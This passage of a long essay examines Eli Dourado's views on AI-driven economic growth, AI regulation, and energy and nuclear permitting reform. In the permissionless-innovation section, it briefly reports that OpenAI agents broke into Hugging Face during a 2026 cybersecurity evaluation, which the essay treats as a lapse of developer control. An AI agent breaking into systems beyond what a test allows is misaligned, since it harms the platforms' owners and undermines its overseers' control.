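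The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey answered Dourado's essay with a case that avoids most of these obstacles. He agreed that better technology is not enough to predict faster growth, and accepted that productivity might stay stagnant in every industry on Dourado's list. But he estimated that the semiconductor industry would become the main driver of faster growth by itself around 2040 if it grew 30 percent a year, or around 2030 if it grew 100 percent a year. Demand would come from AI assistants, therapists, entertainers and personal chefs. He thought the United States would probably allow the necessary solar power and batteries to be built, and that China would take the lead if it did not.

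McCluskey's idea is arithmetically sound, because an industry growing by 30 percent a year adds 2 points to national growth once it makes up about 7 percent of the economy. But chips have to keep their value as they become plentiful. If their price falls as fast as their number rises, the industry's share of the economy does not grow. His best answer is that AI services would replace paid human work, which people spend far more on than media. For that, AI would have to be good enough to work as a therapist or a chef, and cooking would also require a body.

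Dourado and the modelers have not debated each other. The closest thing to that debate is *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 discussion between Clancy and Besiroglu about AI that can do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of it at 65 percent once such AI exists, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

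Clancy's first argument is that automation has a long history. Suppose that machines take over 1 percent of tasks each year and the displaced workers move to the remaining ones. If inventing also gets 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady, much as it did in the twentieth century. For growth to accelerate, AI would have to automate tasks much faster or automate all of them. Besiroglu replied that it probably would, because companies can add computing power far faster than countries can add engineers. He also thought that Clancy's argument worked only if at least a quarter of all tasks remained impossible for AI.

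Clancy then listed obstacles, which he called "a billion little bottlenecks." Several are legal barriers of the kind Dourado describes: planning permission, environmental reviews, clinical trials and professional licenses. Others have nothing to do with law. Diseases take time to progress, so a trial takes time to show whether a drug works. People may want human teachers and musicians, and rival advertisers' uses of AI may cancel each other out. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments at once, launching dozens of rocket designs instead of one a year, and could replace some tests with simulations. He conceded that AI might face bans in law and medicine, but expected the bans to weaken over time because of the money at stake.

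Clancy's strongest reply was that his obstacles add up. Besiroglu has to be right about all of experiments, simulations, regulation and raw materials, while each obstacle only has to hold in some industries. But Clancy still expected advanced AI to raise growth and doubted only that growth would become ten times faster, so his case supports Dourado less than it seems to.

### Productivity

The productivity figures to mid-2026 look good or bad depending on the measure. In the San Francisco Fed's series, utilization-adjusted TFP grew at annual rates of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.30 percent in the fourth, then fell at annual rates of 2.13 and 2.19 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. Output per hour, by contrast, grew by 2.5 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004, according to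 the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026).

Output per hour can rise because companies buy more equipment or work their people and machines harder. Both happened in the second quarter of 2026, when capital grew at an annual rate of 3.2 percent and utilization at 1.9 percent. After statisticians subtract these, no growth is left to attribute to better technology, so on the measure Dourado prefers, AI has not ended the stagnation.

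That settles little about the future. Companies did not lose know-how in early 2026, so the negative figures are partly noise, and the Fed may revise them. A company that spends a year reorganizing around AI also has the expense immediately and the benefit later. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) found no strong evidence of a shift to faster growth, but saw the same mixed signals that came before the boom of the late 1990s. They note that economists recognized that boom only when it was well under way.

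TFP is also a poor indicator of the kind of growth modeled in GATE. Much of that growth comes from building more AI workers, which the national accounts would count as capital, so world output could soar while TFP rose much less.

Most of the modelers don't expect to see signs of explosive growth yet either. Davidson wrote in 2021 that economic trends made explosive growth unlikely for about 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu, who have since founded a startup that aims to automate all work, don't expect AI that can do so until after 2045, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*. Slow growth in 2026 is therefore evidence against people who predicted a boom by now, but it hardly counts against these three.

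### Interest rates

In his 2023 essay, Dourado cited an argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that financial markets were not expecting large gains from AI. It rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = δ + γg

Here δ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. If δ is 1 percent and γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the interest rate from 3 to 11 percent. Fear that AI will kill everyone has a similar effect, because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In 2023 real rates were low even on loans of 30 and 50 years.

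Rates on that scale have still not appeared, as Sumner (2026) noted in May in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*. This is fair evidence that most investors do not expect explosive growth soon. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since investors have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2040.

Smaller changes in rates are hard to interpret. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers over how AI affects the economy's underlying interest rate, and one governor has argued that tariffs were pushing it down. The formula may also fail when AI threatens wages, because low rates could then accompany very fast growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to Blockworks. Workers who own no shares expect to lose their income, so they save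 heavily, which pushes rates down.

### Layoffs

Dourado suggested a simpler test in his 2023 interview with Jarvis. He wanted to know when companies would start laying people off because an AI model could do their jobs, as they had laid off typists after word processors arrived. Until then, he said, companies were not really getting more productive.

He was right that saving an employee an hour a day doesn't raise output if the hour is wasted. But companies can become more productive without dismissing anyone, by selling more with the same staff or by not replacing people who leave. Something like this may be happening. Abdelrahman and Foerster note that the American economy has expanded steadily over the past three years with almost no growth in employment. Heavier investment and an aging workforce could produce the same pattern even if AI contributed little.

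Layoffs are an unreliable sign in the other direction too. American employers dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month, mostly because of weak sales, reorganizations and closures, and managers may prefer to blame AI because it makes them look better than poor sales do. Dourado's example is awkward for him, since companies got rid of their typing pools and the stagnation continued. A company shows a real gain only if it keeps up its output after the layoffs, and national output rises only if the people it dismissed find other useful work.

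### AI's progress in software and research

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on these statistics. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* describes measurements by the evaluator METR, which found that the length of software tasks models could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. At the time, the best models managed tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. AI has also begun to solve open problems in mathematics. On a podcast, staff at Epoch AI said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks had not appeared.

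This is strong evidence against Dourado's 2023 estimate that matching the human brain would take a couple of decades. It also supports the part of Davidson's loop that once looked most speculative, in which machines produce new ideas. If AI can do original mathematics, comparing it to search engines and smartphones is no longer a reliable way to predict its effect on growth.

It is weaker evidence against his account of the economy. Mathematics and software are the fields where AI should advance first if he is right, because proofs and programs don't need permits, patients or construction sites. The essay that describes the METR results also gives a rule of thumb for the limit: if x is the share of the economy that AI automates completely, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x). Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so automating all of it would add about 2 percent to output.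 Automating all cognitive work, roughly 30 percent of the economy, would add a little over 40 percent. Larger gains depend on AI also improving the rest of the economy, by finding better drugs, batteries and building methods that companies can then test, produce and sell.

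## His views on AI regulation, energy and permitting

Dourado has said far more about power plants than about AI regulation. Most of his known views on AI policy come from a few minutes of his 2023 interview with Jarvis, and he did not turn them into proposals. He has argued for specific changes to energy and permitting law, and the federal government has since made some of them.

### AI safety, moderation and open models

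Jarvis told Dourado he was worried about people who wanted to stop AI because of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Jarvis thought the problem deserved attention but feared economic stagnation more. Dourado answered "I agree with you" and changed the subject without explaining why he thought the danger was smaller or what would change his mind. When Jarvis later mentioned someone in Berkeley who expected AI to kill everyone within ten years, Dourado replied that the web had once disappointed him. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of fast growth, but it has little to do with whether a very capable system would be safe.

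Dourado called it "kind of crazy" for companies to make sure that language models never write anything offensive, because people would fight over where to draw the line, as they already did over Twitter and Facebook. He wanted "credibly neutral" models instead. He suggested open-source models that people could run on their own devices, new ways to fund them, and federated training, in which many separate computers train one model together.

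Dourado was right about the fight. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. Open models are only a partial solution because someone still chooses what goes into the training. But users can modify the result or switch to another model. Dourado was talking about offensive speech and did not discuss companies' other reasons for moderating their models, such as keeping them from helping people make weapons.

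He also worried about medicine, where he expected AI to have huge benefits but thought using it properly would "probably" be illegal for a while. He was objecting to existing medical rules, not to new laws about AI.

The main American dispute over AI law since then has been whether Congress should override the states. Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and issued an order on it a month later. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national framework, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog, WLF (2026). Dourado's own position on overriding the states is hard to find. Neil Chilson, who led AI policy at the Abundance Institute, supported a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but Dourado may not have shared his view.

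### Permissionless innovation

The program Dourado directed at Mercatus took a position on AI in July 2016, when two of its researchers answered a White House request for comments on how to govern the technology. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer and Castillo (2016) recommended "permissionless innovation," the principle that people may try new technologies by default and governments deal with problems as they appear. Dourado did not sign the filing, but he had applied the same idea to drones in 2013, when he, Adam Thierer and Jerry Brito urged the Federal Aviation Administration not to write privacy rules before anyone knew how people would use the aircraft.

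Thierer and Castillo credited this principle with the success of the American internet industry. They opposed proposals for a federal agency to certify AI systems, because regulators would be guessing about problems that might never arise. They also thought the term "AI" was too vague to regulate. It covered voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, so a rule meant for one could easily obstruct another. But they accepted that a government could step in early if someone made a compelling case that an invention would do serious harm, and that AI systems that posed substantial risks might need more regulation than the rest.

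Waiting for evidence before regulating is dangerous when nobody can correct the harm afterward. Suppose a rule delays a technology by two years, and society loses 20 units of benefit as a result. If the rule guards against a permanent loss of 1,000 units, it is worth having when it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 2 percentage points. If people could fix the problem later and limit the loss to 50 units, the rule would have to lower the probability by more than 40 points, so waiting for evidence is sensible. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is hard to reverse because nobody can recall the copies.

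The worry is less hypothetical than it was in 2016, when Thierer and Castillo dismissed "killer robotic systems" as fiction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Permissionless innovation is meant to work through lawsuits after the fact, which may be adequate for a break-in but would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay for the damage. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents during a test, though it does not prove that such a catastrophe is likely.

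Defenders of permissionless innovation reply that early rules also do lasting damage, because legislators and agencies seldom go back to fix them. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1956, before the first full-scale American nuclear power station had opened, that every civilian commercial reactor needed a federal license, whatever its design. Seventy years later, Dourado and others were still trying to change that rule.

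### Environmental review

Dourado's most persistent target is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it. Issuing a permit, leasing public land or funding a project can trigger a review. For routine actions, the agency can use a categorical exclusion and skip the detailed study. Otherwise it usually writes an environmental assessment to find out whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, it prepares an environmental impact statement, in which it compares alternatives and answers public comments. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average.

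An agency may approve a harmful project as long as it has reviewed the harm properly. Opponents therefore sue over what the review left out, and if they win, the agency may have to redo it. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors permitting reform, examined appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, but on average 4.2 years passed between the review and the end of the case. A developer can lose its investors during that wait, even if it wins in court. Agencies also write longer reviews to protect themselves from lawsuits, which delays even projects that nobody challenges.

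Defenders of NEPA answer that very few decisions go through the full process. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2014 that agencies used exclusions for about 95 percent of decisions and wrote full impact statements for less than 1 percent. This is a fair point about the government's workload, but large power lines, mines and pipelines often require full statements.

Dourado told Jarvis that NEPA was useful to almost anyone who wanted to stop something. Opponents of offshore wind farms were using it, and so were people who objected to the Biden administration's decision to stop building a border wall. He saw this as politically helpful, because environmentalists who wanted clean energy were starting to see the law as an obstacle. Even so, he expected Congress to pass something marginal, wait a few years, notice that little had been built and only then consider serious reform.

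In the meantime, he was interested in what a president could do alone. No president can repeal an act of Congress, he said, but one who was willing to use political capital "could do quite a lot without Congress." He was thinking about what the "playbook" would be, though he did not describe one in the interview. He also knew that later presidents could easily undo such changes, because the Biden administration had already reversed some of Trump's first-term reforms.

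Events have followed this outline fairly closely. In June 2023 Congress set page limits for reviews and deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump began dismantling the government-wide NEPA regulations, and the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew them the next month, leaving each agency to write its own procedures. In April the Interior Department announced emergency procedures meant to finish assessments of energy projects in about 14 days and impact statements in about 28. A future president could undo these procedures as easily as Trump introduced them.

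The Supreme Court made a more durable change in May 2025. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had rejected the railway's approval, partly because the review did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Most of them said that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should give agencies wide latitude to decide how detailed a review should be. Opponents can still sue, but they have fewer grounds for winning. The ruling does not affect other federal environmental laws, local zoning or state reviews.

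Congress has made smaller changes. A law passed in July 2025 lets a developer pay 125 percent of the expected cost of a review to get an assessment within six months or an impact statement within a year. In December the House passed the SPEED Act, which would give opponents 150 days to sue instead of the usual six years. Dourado told City Journal a year earlier that he used to expect a new permitting reform "basically every two years forever," because each one would be too small. He hoped that Republican control of both chambers and the White House would produce something larger.

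The administration has made permitting easier for some developers but not for others. In 2025 it ordered work to stop on five offshore wind farms that already had their permits, and it required senior officials to sign off on many routine approvals for wind and solar projects. Broad executive discretion helps whichever technologies the president likes. A wind developer may reasonably prefer a slow review to a quick one whose result the next administration can ignore.

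### Geothermal power on federal land

Dourado has promoted geothermal power more than any other energy source. He argues that two decades of fracking gave the oil and gas industry most of the tools that geothermal companies need, and that engineers now have to adapt them to hotter, harder rock. He is also interested in drilling much deeper. He told City Journal that a good conventional well might go down about 5 kilometers, but that wells of 10 to 20 kilometers could reach very hot rock almost anywhere.

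Hotter steam also produces more electricity from the same amount of heat. The theoretical limit on a heat engine's efficiency is

efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the cold side is at 30°C, the limit is 36 percent for a source at 200°C and 55 percent for one at 400°C. Real plants fall well short of both figures, but the advantage of deeper rock remains. It has to pay for the extra drilling, which nobody has yet shown at commercial scale. Quaise, which Dourado has invested in, is one of the companies trying.

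He considers federal land in the West the easiest place to test these methods, but a single project there can need up to six NEPA reviews across leasing, exploration and plant construction. He wanted categorical exclusions for both test wells and commercial projects. Oil and gas companies have had some drilling exclusions since 2005. In January 2025, a month after his interview, the Bureau of Land Management adopted an exclusion for wells that confirm whether a site has usable heat. It covers the early test drilling he cared about, but not building the power plant.

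Geothermal projects can cause harm, which is a reason to keep some review. In 2017 a geothermal project in Pohang, South Korea, set off a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that injured dozens of people. In Nevada, a planned plant threatened the springs where a rare toad lives, and the developer scaled it back after the government listed the toad as endangered. Excluding a small test well from review carries little of this risk, but injecting water at high pressure near a city carries more.

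### Nuclear prototypes and the suit against the NRC

Dourado is as concerned about nuclear companies learning from test reactors as he is about delay. He wants a company to be able to build a cheap test reactor, modeled on SpaceX's early prototypes, in about three months for about $5 million. The company would then use the data in its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The federal government did something similar from 1949, building about 50 experimental reactors in the Idaho desert, though not for $5 million each. One of them, a small Army prototype called SL-1, exploded during maintenance in January 1961 and killed its three operators. The accident shows the limits of the comparison with SpaceX, because a failed reactor, unlike a failed rocket, can leave a site that is dangerous to clean up.

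On December 30, 2024, Texas, Utah and the startup Last Energy sued the NRC, arguing that some small reactors should not need its license. The next month Dourado and Chris Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, supported the suit in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Deregulation* (2025) credits the op-ed to both men. In its opening, reprinted in C3's *A Lawless NRC Obstructs Safe Nuclear Power*, they blame the licensing system for the United States having built only three commercial reactors in 28 years. Koopman said the institute had been a "thought partner" in the case but did not represent any plaintiff, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *States and Startups Are Suing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

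The case depends on one sentence in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires a license for facilities that use enough nuclear material to matter for national security, or use it in a way that affects public health and safety. Koopman and Dourado argued that Congress meant to exempt harmless reactors. Last Energy's design produces about 20 megawatts inside a steel container with foot-thick walls. By the plaintiffs' estimate, even a bad accident would expose a person to less than 1/800 of the radiation from an abdominal CT scan, or roughly a day's exposure from natural sources.

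*NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025) describes the objections to the lawsuit. The government's lawyers said the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court and decades too late, and that Congress accepted the NRC's authority over microreactors in a 2024 law. Several developers who already work with the NRC also oppose the suit, because they would rather have one respected regulator than a different system in each state. They add that the agency is getting faster. NuScale waited 41 months for its first design certification and 22 months for its second, which reused parts of the first. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Michael Buschbacher, answered that the NRC would still decide which designs were safe enough to be exempt.

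More states and startups joined the suit in the spring of 2025. The judge then paused it for settlement talks, and the last confirmed step is an extension of that pause to September 29, 2025. Dourado's connection to the case became closer in December 2025, when the Astera Institute, where he heads strategic investments, led a funding round of more than $100 million for Last Energy. The company's announcement does not mention him, and he wrote the op-ed before joining Astera, but his employer now has a financial interest in the policy he recommended.

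Trump has let developers of test reactors bypass the NRC. A May 2025 order created a program in which the Department of Energy authorizes the reactors instead, with the goal of three reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*. The program is close to what Dourado asked for, though slower and more expensive. The department selected Last Energy in August 2025 and approved its safety analysis in October 2026. The company had already built its pilot plant in Texas but needed to pass one more review before starting the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026).

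In April 2026 the NRC also proposed faster licensing for microreactors, but it concluded that the Atomic Energy Act does not let it issue a general license for an entire reactor, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. Each project would therefore still need its own approval, which falls short of what the plaintiffs want. In July the agency proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," without changing the legal limits.

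Critics worry that the NRC is losing its independence as it cuts delays. In the spring of 2025 the administration fired a Democratic commissioner and told the agency to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, Camacho reports. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has long argued that small reactors are not automatically safer. Each one holds less radioactive material, but developers may use the small size to justify weaker containment, fewer staff and sites closer to where people live. Dourado's case is strongest for a design whose worst accident would be trivial, but someone independent of the developer has to check the calculation showing that.

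### Power for data centers

Dourado does not seem to have written much about data centers. The op-ed mentions soaring energy demand only in general terms. Others in the lawsuit have made the connection more directly. In the *Texas v. NRC First Amended Complaint* (2025), the plaintiffs cite an Arizona proposal to make it easier to install small reactors at large industrial sites, including data centers, and Last Energy plans to put its reactors near them.

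Data centers use enough electricity to affect policy. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and the power plants and power lines that serve them. The microreactor rule is also partly for data centers, according to *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026).

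In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, in Tennessee, as utilities and technology companies looked for new sources of power (Rowe, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*, 2026). In November it approved four reactors for the chemical company Dow (The Texas Tribune, *Dow gets approval for four advanced nuclear reactors in Texas*, 2026). The NRC (2026) said it had prepared a shorter assessment for the Dow project instead of a full impact statement, and had finished it ahead of schedule.

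AI is only partly responsible. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to modernize, with support from both parties, and Dow wants its reactors to supply heat and power to a chemical plant. Companies with construction permits still have to build the reactors at a tolerable cost and get permission to operate them, while data center developers want power within a year or two. Many developers are turning to natural gas, but they face a turbine shortage and slow grid connections. AI has given politicians a reason to loosen the bottleneck Dourado described, but it has also increased the amount of new power needed.

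Households may pay for some of this. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. Every plant that wins receives the same price, so new demand can raise the cost for all customers. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centers, including some not yet built.

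ITIF, a think tank that generally supports the technology industry, argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that heavy electricity use is a problem only if it causes a concrete failure, such as higher household costs or a less reliable grid. The PJM auction looks like such a failure. However, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consulting firm Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Growing demand can limit price increases in this way only while a region has spare capacity.

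Regulators can also make data centers carry more of the risk. Since 2025, large new data centers served by AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers if a project shrinks after the utility has built lines for it, but it doesn't address the price of power in PJM's auctions.
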